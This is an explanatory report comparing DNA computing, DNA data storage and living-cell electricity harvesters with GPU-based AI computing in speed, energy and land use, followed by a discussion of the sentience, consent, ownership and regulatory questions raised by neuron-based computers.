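Chemists can also speed up the reactions. *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling* describes a network for eight digits that needed about 36 hours at 25°C. Freezing and thawing it three times cut this to under 20 minutes, making it at least a hundred times faster. With a similar speedup, the nine-digit network would perform about one operation every three seconds.

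Extra tubes would not help a language model produce a single token sooner, because its layers have to run in order. At 20 minutes per layer, a model with 100 layers would take 33 hours and use up a new set of molecules for each token.

### What the energy claim leaves out

Te Vrugt lists energy efficiency as a major advantage of DNA computers, which run on chemical reactions that need no electricity. The claim goes back to Adleman, who calculated that one joule of chemical energy could drive 2×10<sup>19</sup> ligations. That is within a factor of 17 of the thermodynamic limit Adleman gives for irreversible operations. Supercomputers in 1994 performed at most 10<sup>9</sup> operations per joule. An H100 performs 2.8×10<sup>12</sup>, so DNA is still about seven million times as efficient by this measure.

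Adleman's figure covers only the joining reaction. He expected making and copying the DNA to use little energy compared with a supercomputer, but this is doubtful for an experiment of his size. A PCR machine that draws 300 watts uses about a million joules in an hour. If the whole experiment had used only that much, its 10<sup>14</sup> ligations would come to 10<sup>8</sup> per joule, a tenth of the figure for supercomputers at the time.

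A larger reaction would spread this overhead over more operations. With 10<sup>20</sup> ligations and the same hour of heating, the figure would be 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule, about 36 times that of an H100. But each ligation only extends a random route by one step, and almost all the routes are wrong, so an algorithm that never explores those routes doesn't need the operations that extend them.

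Making the strands is the main hidden use of energy in a DNA neural network. An estimate favorable to DNA for the nine-digit network counts only the weight molecules, at about 60 bases each, and assumes that attaching a base takes no more energy than one of Adleman's ligations. The total is about 2×10<sup>−4</sup> joules for 240 operations, which is over two million times as much energy per operation as an H100 uses. Real synthesis needs far more, because machines wash the growing strands with solvents and fresh chemicals for every base.

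Smaller volumes would reduce the waste. Caltech says the learning network can work in a tiny droplet with billions of strands. If the nine-digit network needed only one billion strands of 30 bases, the same minimum would fall to about 17 times the H100's energy per operation. The network would still have to be made again for the next pattern, so it would use this energy each time.

### Circuits that run more than once

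A strand-displacement circuit runs down as its gates and fuel form more stable combinations that no longer react. *Heat-rechargeable computation in DNA logic circuits and neural networks* (Song and Qian, October 2025) presents a way to recharge it. Heating separates the paired strands. Song and Qian designed the strands to return to their starting arrangement as they cool, instead of settling into the most stable one. The circuit can then process a new input. Lara Translate's *DNA circuits store data* reports that a system of more than 200 different molecules completed at least 16 rounds.

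This removes the need for new strands in every round, but heating takes energy. Warming 0.16 millilitres of water from 20°C to 90°C, the temperature at which Cherry assembled the 2018 gates, takes about 47 joules. An H100 could perform 1.3×10<sup>14</sup> operations with that energy, while the nine-digit network performs 240. Recharging is most attractive where heat is already available, such as near a warm machine. A reset that returns every strand to its starting partner would presumably also erase anything a network had learned, unless the designers protected the molecules that stored it.

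In *Reusable Noncomplementary DNA-Based Neural Network*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) want DNA networks to learn repeatedly on one platform, an ability that has made electronic networks successful. Te Vrugt describes a theoretical design in which fresh molecules continuously flow into a small chamber and used ones flow out. The concentrations inside rise and fall in a steady rhythm. An input disturbs this rhythm, and a simple readout converts the disturbance into an output, as in reservoir computing. The chamber could run for as long as someone supplied new DNA.

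Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron*, changed which connections in a DNA neural network work by changing the acidity of the solution. Some of the network's gates stay folded shut until the solution is acidic enough, and each gate's DNA sequence sets the acidity at which it opens. In mild acid, only some of the connections work, and the network sorts 64-bit patterns into two broad classes. More acid activates the rest, and the network then distinguishes four patterns. The team also switched a single two-input neuron on and off repeatedly by adding acid and alkali.

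This flexibility is useful, but it differs from learning because the researchers chose all the connections in advance, and acidity only selects which ones take part. It also differs from recharging because the reactions still consume input strands and gates.

### Diagnosis and work inside the body

DNA circuits have better prospects where the input is already a molecule. Many diseases change the amounts of RNA in blood or tissue, and RNA strands can directly take part in strand displacement. An electronic test must first convert these amounts into electrical signals. Fischer and colleagues point out that each conversion adds delay, noise and energy loss, and that in some sensing systems the conversion uses most of the energy. A DNA circuit could combine the evidence from many RNA molecules within the sample and produce a single colour change.

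The weaknesses described above matter much less for such a test. A patient can often wait an hour for a result, clinics throw used tests away anyway, and a few dozen inputs may be enough. *Breast Tumor Diagnosis Based on Molecular Learning Vector Quantization Neural Networks* reports a DNA network that classifies breast tumours by finding the stored example closest to the sample. Using it inside the body would first require converting tumour RNA into suitable DNA strands, which so far has only been proposed.

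Huang and Noh suggest training a circuit on samples from the patient, or on fluid from small tissues grown from the patient's cells. The circuit could then score later samples, or release a drug when it detected a certain pattern. They also note that enzymes in body fluids can destroy the DNA that stores the circuit's memory, and that unwanted reactions are a bigger problem in larger circuits. A circuit that controls drug release would need to be much more reliable than today's learning network.

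Proteins may be better suited to work inside cells because a cell can make them from added genes and keep replacing them. *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* (Britto Bisso, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a protein network called perceptein. It sets its weights using protein-cutting enzymes and tags that mark proteins for destruction. In tests, it controlled whether a cell died in response to a pattern of inputs. A future version might kill only cells that show several signs of cancer at once. Like many DNA networks, perceptein cannot represent negative weights, so it cannot directly count one signal as evidence against another.

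Caltech's *Heat rechargeable design powers nanoscale molecular machines* describes more distant hopes, such as an aircraft coating that senses stress and repairs its own cracks. A silicon chip would be poorly suited to such a job, however efficient it was.

### DNA as a data archive

DNA can also store data without computing anything. Each base is one of four kinds, so it can represent up to two bits. Software translates a file into base sequences, and a synthesis machine makes the strands. To recover the file, a sequencing machine reads the strands and software corrects the errors.

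DNA's main strength is its storage density. Adleman estimated about one bit per cubic nanometre, or 10<sup>21</sup> bits per cubic centimetre. Fischer and colleagues give a lower figure of 10<sup>19</sup>, which is still over a million terabytes per cubic centimetre. At that density, ten trillion tokens of training text, or about 40 terabytes, would fit in a speck the size of a grain of salt.

Te Vrugt goes further, writing that a ping-pong ball of DNA could hold all the data humanity has generated by 2025. This doesn't fit the density given in the same list, one bit per cubic nanometre, at which a ping-pong ball would hold about 4 zettabytes (4×10<sup>21</sup> bytes). Common estimates put the data created in 2025 alone at over 170 zettabytes, though much of that is temporary and nobody would want to keep it.

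DNA also lasts. Researchers have read fragments about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland. Storing dry DNA takes no power, and a chemist can copy a whole archive cheaply with PCR. The format will not become obsolete as long as people sequence DNA for medicine.

Writing data into DNA is the main obstacle. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski spent about $7,000 on synthesis to store 2 megabytes, or $3,500 per megabyte. At a hundredth of that price, a terabyte would still cost $35 million, and the 40 terabytes of training text would cost $1.4 billion. A terabyte of hard disk costs tens of dollars. To compete on price alone, synthesis would have to become about a hundred million times cheaper than in 2017, although an archive that lasts for centuries would avoid the cost of replacing disks every few years.

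Writing is also slow, because machines build each strand one base at a time. If a machine grows N different strands at once and takes t seconds to add a base to each, then:

writing speed = 2N/t bits per second

A machine that grows a million strands at once, taking five minutes to add each base, writes about 830 bytes per second and would need 38 years to write a terabyte. With a billion strands, it would need two weeks. Adding strands does not make any one strand grow faster, however. A strand of 150 bases still takes over 12 hours, so even a very short file would take that long.

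Retrieval takes hours as well. Each strand carries an address, so PCR can selectively copy the strands that belong to the wanted file. Someone then has to prepare the copies, sequence them and decode the result. In 2019 Microsoft and the University of Washington automated the entire process, and their machine took 21 hours to write and read back the word "hello". Larger machines handle far more data in the same time, but the chemical steps still have to happen one after another.

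An AI developer could reasonably use DNA to store old training data or a finished model for decades, if writing DNA became cheap enough. DNA would be too slow for running the model, because memory speed already limits AI chips. An H100 needs 3 milliseconds to read a 10-gigabyte model from its own memory, and a ten-hour retrieval from DNA would take 12 million times as long.

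## Electricity from living cells

Living cells release energy by moving electrons from food to oxygen in many small steps, and they store some of it by pumping ions across membranes. A biohybrid harvester sends part of this flow through a wire. Faria, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Bioelectrochemical Systems*, trace the idea to Potter, who more than a century ago drew a current from yeast as it digested sugar. Most developers today aim to power small sensors and medical implants. Whether harvesters could also supply a data centre depends mainly on how much power they produce per square metre.

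### Current from microbes, enzymes and sunlight

Some bacteria that live without oxygen pass their electrons to minerals outside the cell. In a microbial fuel cell, they pass them to an electrode instead. Bacteria such as *Geobacter* and *Shewanella* break down organic matter, often in wastewater, and transfer the electrons through proteins in their outer membranes or through small carrier molecules. The electrons travel through the circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen and protons to form water. Engineers usually keep oxygen away from the bacteria because they could pass electrons directly to it, which would reduce the current.

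Enzymatic fuel cells use isolated enzymes instead of whole cells. An enzyme such as glucose oxidase, attached to one electrode, takes electrons from sugar, and an enzyme on the other electrode passes them to oxygen. Kawaguchi, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Microfluidic Biofuel Cells*, explain that electrons can jump efficiently only across gaps of less than 1.4 nanometres, which is why many designs add carrier molecules. Enzymes generally produce far more power than microbes for their size, but nothing repairs them when they break down. They also waste most of the fuel. Glucose oxidase takes only two of the 24 electrons that a glucose molecule releases when fully oxidised.

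In photosynthetic cells, the energy comes from light. A protein complex called photosystem II uses light to split water, which frees electrons. The cell normally uses these electrons to make sugar, but some escape. Collecting them with a nearby electrode is called biophotovoltaics. According to *Living Photoanodes for Solar-Driven Water Oxidation* (Egan, Victoria and Zhang, 2026), researchers mostly use cyanobacteria, which have fewer membranes for the electrons to cross than algae do.

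Photosystem II also works outside the cell. With an added carrier chemical, the isolated protein has produced 930 microamperes per square centimetre. The highest figure Egan and colleagues list for an electrode covered in whole cells is 245. But the oxygen the protein generates leads to damage, and electrodes that use the isolated protein start to fail within minutes. A living cell rebuilds the damaged part as often as twice an hour.

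### A microprocessor powered by cyanobacteria

In 2022, Bombelli, Savanth and colleagues from the University of Cambridge, the chip designer Arm and other institutions described the best-known harvester, a device about the size of an AA battery with cyanobacteria growing on aluminium wool. *Powering a Microprocessor by Photosynthesis* reports that the device, which sat on a windowsill in Cambridge, ran an Arm Cortex-M0+, a simple processor common in small electronics, for 27 weeks without a battery or artificial light. The processor alternated between 45 minutes of adding whole numbers and 15 minutes on standby. It completed 1.23×10<sup>11</sup> clock cycles, which an H100 GPU would complete in just over a minute.

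The device supplied about 1 microwatt on average, and the processor needs at least 0.3. Over 27 weeks, the device supplied 17 joules, which an H100 uses in a fortieth of a second. An ordinary alkaline AA battery holds around 10,000 joules, enough to run the same processor for the battery's whole shelf life. The device powered only the processor. The *Supplementary Materials for “Powering a Microprocessor by Photosynthesis”* (2022) show that the rest of the test chip, the circuit board and the computer that logged the results ran on mains electricity.

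The device was reliable, however. The processor lost power only once, when the team deliberately chilled the chip with an ice pack. The University of Cambridge's *Algae-powered computing* (2022) reports that the device had run for a year and was still running, and that it also worked in the dark.

It is uncertain how much of the energy came from sunlight, because aluminium is itself a fuel. An aluminium–air battery produces electricity as the metal oxidises, and Chemistry World describes the Cambridge device as such a battery with cyanobacteria added. Bombelli and colleagues suggest that the microbes may supply the electrons themselves, or may only create conditions around the metal, such as more alkaline water, that cause the aluminium to oxidise and supply them.

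The microbes clearly matter. An early prototype produced 0.36 microwatts per square centimetre in the light and 0.20 in the dark, but only about 0.04 without microbes. A chemical that blocks photosynthesis reduced the response to light, and sterilising the electrode almost eliminated it. Microbes that merely helped the aluminium to oxidise could produce the same results, though. Electrical tests ruled out fast corrosion, but slow corrosion would be enough. Each aluminium atom gives up three electrons, so the mass of metal needed to supply a current I for a time t is:

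m = MIt/3F

M is the mass of one mole of aluminium, 27 grams, and F is the charge on one mole of electrons, 96,485 coulombs. The average current was 1.4 microamperes, and sustaining it for 27 weeks would consume 2.1 milligrams of aluminium. The electrode weighed 0.7 grams, so it could have supplied all the electricity by losing 0.3% of its mass.

Bombelli and colleagues believe that electrons from the microbes make an important contribution in older devices, which kept responding to light even after a thick layer had built up on the metal. They did not measure how much the aluminium contributed. Repeating the experiment with an electrode that does not corrode, such as carbon, would help to determine this. Smelting new aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or 35,000 joules for this electrode, which is about 2,000 times the energy the device delivered in 27 weeks.

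### Human cells that respond to light

Electric eels produce electricity from differences in ion concentration. Each cell in the eel's electric organ produces a small voltage, and thousands of cells in a row add up to hundreds of volts. If a membrane lets through only one kind of ion, with a single positive charge, the voltage across it is:

V = (kT/e) ln(c<sub>1</sub>/c<sub>2</sub>)

Here c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the ion's concentrations on the two sides, e is the charge of one electron, and k and T are Boltzmann's constant and the temperature, as in the Landauer limit.

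In *Implantable Light-Powered Human Designer Cells for Electrical Energy Generation*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this principle to human kidney cells. They added genes for two channels that let positive ions into the cell when lit, and for a pump that uses light to push protons out. The cells sit in a chamber next to a second chamber that holds only fluid. Half an hour of light raises the proton concentration around the cells about 40-fold. Protons then cross a membrane into the second chamber, which drives a current through the wire between the two electrodes. The formula gives only 0.1 volts for a 40-fold difference, but the team measured 0.4 volts, so other ions or reactions at the electrodes presumably contribute.

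A version small enough to implant in mice produced at most 0.08 microwatts per square centimetre, or 0.0027% of the light that reached it. The paper's discussion section gives about 0.1 milliwatts per square centimetre, over a thousand times as much. This is almost certainly a unit error, because it would imply an efficiency of 3%. Seven larger devices connected in series lit an LED.

Other researchers have copied the eel without using living cells. In 2017 Thomas Schroeder and colleagues stacked gels with different salt concentrations and reached 110 volts, but each gel cell produced only about 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre. The voltage of such a stack falls as the salt concentrations even out.

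### A generator inside heart tissue

*A biohybrid mesh harvester for distributed energy harvesting in living tissues* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a generator powered by heart tissue, which bends it with each beat. The generator is a flexible mesh, 7 by 8 millimetres, with ribbons thinner than a human hair. The ribbons carry 64 strips of a piezoelectric material, which produces a voltage when stretched or squeezed. The team seeded the mesh with heart muscle cells grown from human stem cells. The cells formed a sheet around the ribbons and began to contract about 0.4 times per second.

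The first version produced only 9 millivolts from each group of four strips. When a layered ribbon bends, one side stretches and the other shortens, while a plane in between keeps its length. At a distance y from this plane, in a ribbon bent to a radius R, the material stretches by a fraction:

ε = y/R

The piezoelectric film lay 0.12 micrometres from the plane and hardly stretched. Wang and colleagues added plastic on top of the strips, which increased the distance to 0.75 micrometres. They also thickened the film, but left the rest of the mesh thin so that the tissue could still bend it. The voltage rose to between 450 and 750 millivolts, figures that include a large correction for the effect of the measuring equipment.

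Each contraction produced about 7 trillionths of a joule, apparently per group of strips. That is an average of 3 trillionths of a watt per group, or 45 trillionths for the whole mesh if all 16 groups perform equally well. It would take more than 20,000 meshes to match the Cambridge device. The energy comes from the nutrients that feed the heart cells, which someone has to supply in the culture fluid when the cells are outside the body.

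Wang and colleagues also report a power density of over 10 microwatts per cubic centimetre, more than ten times that of earlier implants of this kind. The figure sounds high because the mesh is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and so has very little volume. At that density, a single layer would produce less than 0.01 microwatts per square centimetre.

### Peak output and sustained output

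Published power figures for harvesters are easy to misread because some are per area and others per volume, and converting between them requires the device's thickness. Figures per area also come in several units. One watt per square metre equals 0.1 milliwatts, or 100 microwatts, per square centimetre.

Reviews also contain errors. Faria and colleagues report that some large microbial fuel cells produce 7.3 to 18.1 milliwatts per square centimetre, or 73 to 181 watts per square metre. The highest value in a list of laboratory results in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Redox Species and Bio-Derived Electrodes* is 7.28 watts per square metre, so the larger figures are probably in the wrong units. *Recent Advances in Scaling up Bioelectrochemical Systems* gives the power density of a 100-litre wastewater plant as 2.1 watt-hours per cubic metre, but watt-hours are a unit of energy, not power.

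Peak figures are also a poor guide to long-term output. *Mitigating cathode biofouling in membrane-less MFCs using CuO-doped activated carbon* describes a microbial fuel cell that peaked at 6 watts per square metre and fell to about 1 after 30 days, as its fuel ran low and microbes grew over the second electrode. Keeping the wastewater flowing lowered the peak but made the output steadier. Of 30 earlier photosynthetic devices listed in the Cambridge supplement, the most powerful ran for only one hour.

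| Harvester | Laboratory peak (microwatts per cm²) | Later or sustained output (microwatts per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Microbial, still wastewater (*Mitigating cathode biofouling*) | 600 | About 100 after 30 days |
| Microbial, flowing wastewater (*Mitigating cathode biofouling*) | 380 | 250 to 300 from day 5 to day 25 |
| Enzymes, implanted in a rat (Faria and colleagues) | 194 | Not given |
| Enzymes, sweat during exercise (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | 5 to 70 | Not given |
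| Enzymes, tears (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | 3.5 | Not given |
| Photosynthetic, most powerful earlier device (Cambridge supplement) | 81 | Ran for 1 hour |
| Cyanobacteria on aluminium (Bombelli and colleagues) | 4.2 | 0.06 over 27 weeks |
| Light-powered human cells (Xue and colleagues) | 0.08 | Similar a day later |
| Mesh in heart tissue (Wang and colleagues) | 0.00008 | Not given |

Only the Cambridge device has a sustained output figure from outside a laboratory. That figure, 0.06, is its average output divided by the area of its front, 31 by 60 millimetres. It reflects the power the processor drew, so the device might have been able to supply somewhat more.

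*Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells* reports that the output of microbial fuel cells does not rise in proportion to their size and calls large-scale power production unfeasible at present.

### The area a data centre would need

A very large AI data centre may draw 1 gigawatt. Harvesters producing 0.1 milliwatts per square centimetre, or 1 watt per square metre, would need to cover 1,000 square kilometres to supply it, nearly two thirds the size of Greater London. Few of these devices can sustain that output. *Electroconductive hydrogel as an anode for the Arthrospira platensis based photobiofuel cell* says that photosynthetic devices typically produce no more than a tenth as much.

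| Source | Watts per square metre | Area for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge device, average in use | 0.0006 | 1.8 million km² |
| Light-powered human cells, measured peak | 0.0008 | 1.25 million km² |
| Photosynthetic devices, top of the typical range | 0.1 | 10,000 km² |
| Harvester at 0.1 milliwatts per cm² | 1 | 1,000 km² |
| Solar panels, averaged over day and night | 40 | 25 km² |

The solar figure assumes 20%-efficient panels and sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A solar farm might cover two or three times that area because it needs gaps between its rows of panels.

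Making more of the small devices would not help much either. Bombelli and colleagues cite a forecast of a trillion connected gadgets by 2035. A trillion Cambridge devices would produce about 1 megawatt, a thousandth of what the data centre needs. The devices' second electrode contains platinum. If it has as much platinum per square centimetre as the prototype's electrode, a trillion devices would need over 1,000 tonnes, roughly as much platinum as the world mines in six years.

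Microbial and enzymatic fuel cells work without sunlight, but they need fuel. Sewage contains roughly 20 watts of chemical energy per person, so even a perfect microbial fuel cell would need the sewage of 50 million people to produce 1 gigawatt. To produce the same power, an enzymatic cell that takes two electrons from each glucose molecule at half a volt would consume about 59 million tonnes of sugar a year, a third of world production.

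### Why photosynthesis does not beat solar panels

Zhang and Plumeré (2026), in *Photosystem-Based Biophotoelectrodes for Solar Energy Conversion*, put the quantum efficiency of photosynthetic proteins near 100%, meaning that nearly every photon they absorb moves an electron. The share of sunlight's energy that can be collected from living cells as electricity is much lower. The proteins in cyanobacteria and plants absorb little of the infrared light that carries about half of the sun's energy, each electron loses some of its energy on the way through the cell, and the cell uses most of the electrons for its own growth.

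Crops store less than 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, and microalgae in bioreactors store less than 3%, according to Egan and colleagues. Biophotovoltaics could do better in principle, because they collect electrons before the cell uses them to make biomass. *Understanding the electron pathway fluidity of Synechocystis in biophotovoltaics* puts the efficiency of the water-splitting step at 10–30%. But whole devices typically convert less than 1% of the light into electricity, compared with well above 15% for commercial silicon panels, according to *The Impact of Redox Mediators on the Electrogenic and Physiological Properties*.

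A photosynthetic harvester and a solar panel both run on sunlight, so the less efficient one needs more land for the same output. The best argument for the living version is that cells repair and copy themselves, as *Enhancing the Cellular Robustness of Cyanobacteria to Improve the Stability and Efficiency* points out. This could make the active material very cheap. But the electrodes, containers and wiring must still be manufactured, and a harvester that produces 1 watt per square metre could compete only if these parts cost a fortieth as much per square metre as a solar panel. Solar panels already last for decades without repairing themselves. Working at night is no great advantage, because the cells use energy they stored during the day, and a panel with a battery can do the same.

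### Sensors, implants and neuron computers

The people who build these devices seldom claim otherwise. *A Computer Powered by Algae* (2025), written by one of the Cambridge device's creators, says that the device does not solve the energy crisis and recommends it for environmental sensors and weather stations where changing batteries is impractical. A microwatt is useful there because a short radio message takes only around 100 microjoules, so a sensor with one microwatt to spare could store enough energy to send one every two minutes.

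Microbial fuel cells clean water as they work, so a treatment plant that uses them could be worthwhile even if it had no electricity left over. *Recent Advances in Scaling up Bioelectrochemical Systems* describes a 700-litre stack of 18 cells that treated household wastewater without any outside energy.

Enzymatic cells are better suited to implants, since blood and tissue fluid already contain glucose and oxygen. The cell implanted in a rat produced 38.7 microwatts, and a pacemaker needs only around 10. But Faria and colleagues still list 12 months of continuous operation as a target, while a pacemaker's battery lasts about ten years. Harvesters can also serve as sensors. The current from an enzymatic cell can indicate sugar or lactate levels, and the heart mesh's voltage changes with each contraction.

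None of these devices could practically run a neuron computer. A CL1 draws 22.7 watts, as much as 22 million Cambridge devices produce. A harvester producing 1 watt per square metre would need to cover 23 square metres to power it, while a solar panel of about 0.6 square metres with a battery would be enough.

The neurons themselves need far less power. At the brain's average power use per neuron, the 200,000 cells in a CL1 use about 46 microwatts, only slightly more than the rat implant produced. But neurons run on glucose and oxygen, not electricity, and an enzymatic fuel cell in the same fluid would compete with them for both. A microbial fuel cell would bring bacteria close to a culture that has to stay sterile.

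## Consent, moral status and law as limits on growth

By the earlier estimate, one neuron computer would need 2 billion to 24 billion neurons to match the efficiency of an H100. A dog's brain has about 2 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion. A competitive machine would therefore contain about as many neurons as an animal that most people believe can suffer. The number of neurons alone does not show whether the machine could suffer, because people born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about four fifths of the human brain's neurons, are conscious. But many of the other changes that would make neural tissue compute better would also make it more like a brain that feels.

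### Whether today's tissue could feel anything

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report on ethics and regulation in the UK, defines sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. This definition is much stricter than the one in the 2022 Pong paper. The report finds a broad scientific consensus that today's brain organoids are not sentient.

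The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which reports on a November 2025 meeting of scientists, ethicists and patient advocates, gives the main reasons to doubt that organoids are conscious. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless researchers transplant them into an animal, they also have no senses, no way to act on the world and no body to regulate. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) quotes Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who co-organised the meeting, as saying that organoids "don't have the right architecture" to be brains. The article compares calling an organoid a brain to calling a broom closet or a stairwell a skyscraper. Alysson Muotri is among the few researchers who think organoids may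 already be conscious in "their own way."

Small size is a weaker reason to doubt that neural cultures are sentient. Organoids can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient. A CL1 has only about 200,000 neurons, in a flat layer.

Nobody can directly test whether an organoid is conscious, because theories of consciousness disagree about what it requires. Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* adds that organoids cannot show distress with their bodies as animals do, and that consciousness in organoids may not come with the same brain activity as it does in people.

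Most of the reasons for thinking that organoids feel nothing also describe shortcomings that developers want to fix.

| What current tissue lacks | How researchers are trying to add it |
|---|---|
| Size | Artificial channels that carry oxygen to the inner cells |
| Connected brain regions | Assembloids, including one from 2025 that joins sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids |
| Senses | Sensor data that software converts into electrical pulses |
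| A way to act | Closed-loop control of a game or robot |
| A body to regulate | No computing project needs this, because machines keep the cells alive |

The last row could matter a lot. Some theories tie feeling to the regulation of a living body, and if they are right, even a very large culture might feel nothing. Other theories emphasise how information flows between brain regions, and developers hope to improve this flow.

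### Precaution and warning signs

The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls something a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it can feel. In 2021 Birch and colleagues assessed crabs, lobsters, octopuses and their relatives against eight criteria, some about nervous systems and some about behaviour. Their approach influenced the UK's decision to give these animals legal protection without waiting for certainty. According to BioEdge, Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu would similarly screen organoids for unexpected mental abilities and, when in doubt, overestimate their moral status.

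Overestimating the moral status of living tissue does harm if it delays treatments for brain disease, but much less if the tissue only does computing that a chip could do instead.

Participants in the Asilomar Conference suggested comparing organoids with animals of known abilities, and watching for sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. Under their proposal, certain combinations of size, complexity and function would trigger a mandatory ethics review. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics would also consider how researchers use the tissue, for example whether they connect it to a computer through which it interacts with its surroundings, as every closed-loop experiment does.

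Some of these markers are already present. Researchers reported complex oscillations in organoids in 2019, and any culture that plays a game responds to stimuli. The markers therefore work only in combination or with a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. Behaviour is an especially poor guide in a neuron computer because the decoder determines what the tissue's activity means.

As a rough comparison, Greely notes that an assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and is confident that mice feel pain. Thomas Hartung is less worried. He told Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, that experiments are still very far from producing anything relevant for ethicists. An ethicist nonetheless attends all of his laboratory meetings.

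### The "brain farming" argument

After DayOne announced its partnership with Cortical Labs in March 2026, one critic called for an immediate moratorium on using living neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure, while letting regulated research continue. The critic does not believe that today's systems are sentience candidates, but argues that investment in biological data centres depends on the assumption that the tissue does not matter morally. Customers will want more capable systems, so companies will build more complex tissue, and the assumption will become doubtful just when it is most expensive to give up. The industry could also present itself as green, which would make its opponents look hostile to sustainable computing.

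The worry is reasonable, since animal farming continues despite widespread agreement that farm animals can suffer. A moratorium would also cost little today. The 140 units in Melbourne and Singapore would cost $4.9 million at list price and contain about 28 million neurons in total, fewer than half as many as one mouse has.

The proposal's main weakness is that its limit depends on whether the use is commercial. It would stop a company from renting out a flat culture of 200,000 neurons but allow a university to grow a far more complex assembloid. If the concern is suffering, the limit should depend on the tissue instead. Regulators would also struggle to separate research from commerce, because many of the companies' customers are researchers.

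Some scientists also fear that exaggerated claims about biocomputing will lead to broad restrictions that hold back medical work. The Asilomar report advises against banning research on the basis of speculation, though it accepts that nobody can be sure worrying capacities will never emerge. Neuron computers may also never be useful enough to support a large industry, which would make a moratorium less urgent but would also mean that little would be lost by having one.

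A limit based on the tissue itself would be fairer, but there is no agreed threshold and nobody to enforce one. A simple interim rule could require companies to get permission before building connected tissue with more neurons than a bee's brain. This would address much of the worry about incentives without affecting any CL1 now in use.

### What donors agreed to

The neurons in these machines usually come from donated skin or blood cells. Donors commonly give broad consent, which covers many kinds of future research without naming them. A *Nature* article of July 2026, *Researchers are building computers that run on brain organoids — but have neglected a major ethical issue*, questioned whether this is enough. According to Gubailovsky's summary for the Russian magazine TechInsider, the problem is that donors have not given informed consent to the use of their cells in computer engineering.

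Someone who donated skin cells to help cure a disease might not want neurons grown from them to be used to play Doom. Some donors might also have religious objections to human–machine hybrids. In The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, John Evans, a sociologist who has surveyed public opinion, says that many people think organoids keep a connection to the donor. This belief can affect what donors would agree to, even though scientists know that an organoid does not share its donor's thoughts.

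*Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, reviews 13 studies and finds broad but qualified support for brain organoid research. In a Japanese survey of 326 people, 36% rejected broad consent for making brain organoids and 37% said it would depend on the circumstances, so at most 27% accepted it without conditions. Japanese respondents were also more concerned about unanticipated risks, commercialisation and reproductive cloning than about consciousness. A US study of 2,095 people found no link between support for the research and how conscious people thought the organoids were.

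These results are not very robust, because answers change with the wording and many people find the subject hard to follow. In one experiment, about a quarter of participants failed the comprehension checks. But the results suggest that companies could lose public support over concerns about consent and profit long before anyone detects feeling in lab-grown tissue.

Under dynamic consent, researchers keep in touch with donors and ask for consent again when a new use arises. This is expensive, some donors do not want further contact, and banks do not routinely keep the information needed to trace them. Under another model, consent for governance, donors approve the rules and the oversight body instead of each study. Inarimori and colleagues favour combining the two, with short briefings at key points.

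Neither model works unless someone knows how the cells are being used. FinalSpark does not require customers to disclose how they intend to use its organoids, so it cannot fully inform donors.

### Who owns the cells

Donors usually have little control over their cells once a laboratory has turned them into a line that can multiply indefinitely. They may have a right to withdraw, but they often cannot use it after that point. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a patient, John Moore, did not own a cell line that researchers had made from his spleen, but that his doctor should have disclosed a financial interest in it.

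Under UK patent law, an inventor can patent an organoid made from reprogrammed adult cells if it meets the usual tests, but not one that requires the destruction of an embryo. It is unclear whether organoids made from existing embryonic cell lines can be patented. Companies that use reprogrammed cells, such as Cortical Labs, therefore face the fewest obstacles to patenting.

In a Dutch study of 19 patients with neurological disorders, participants generally accepted commercial involvement but worried about excessive profit and losing control. Some people see donation as a gift, like giving blood, while others would like research updates, cheaper care or money in return.

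### The rules in late 2026

The main international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). The guidelines are not law, but funders and journals often require researchers to follow them. The ISSCR sees no evidence so far that organoids are conscious or feel pain, and tells researchers to stay alert as the tissue becomes more complex.

| Country or body | Rules for brain organoids in a dish |
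|---|---|
| ISSCR | Researchers only have to report the work, however complex the organoid |
| United Kingdom | No law covers making or using them, because the Human Tissue Act excludes material created outside the body |
| Germany | Strict limits on embryonic stem cells do not apply to reprogrammed adult cells |
| United States | No federal law addresses them directly, and privately funded work faces fewer restrictions |
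| China | Guidelines from April 2025 call for specialist ethics committees, renewed consent when research changes direction, and monitoring for signs of consciousness |

China's guidelines appear to be the first to deal specifically with organoids, but they set no numerical limits. None of the four countries in the Nuffield comparison caps the size or complexity of neural tissue in a dish. The comparison does not cover Australia, Singapore or Switzerland, where the commercial sites are.

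Private companies may also lack the ethics committees that universities have. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists, and Brett Kagan co-wrote a set of recommendations from an Asia-Pacific working group (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026, in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*). These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can abandon them when they become inconvenient.

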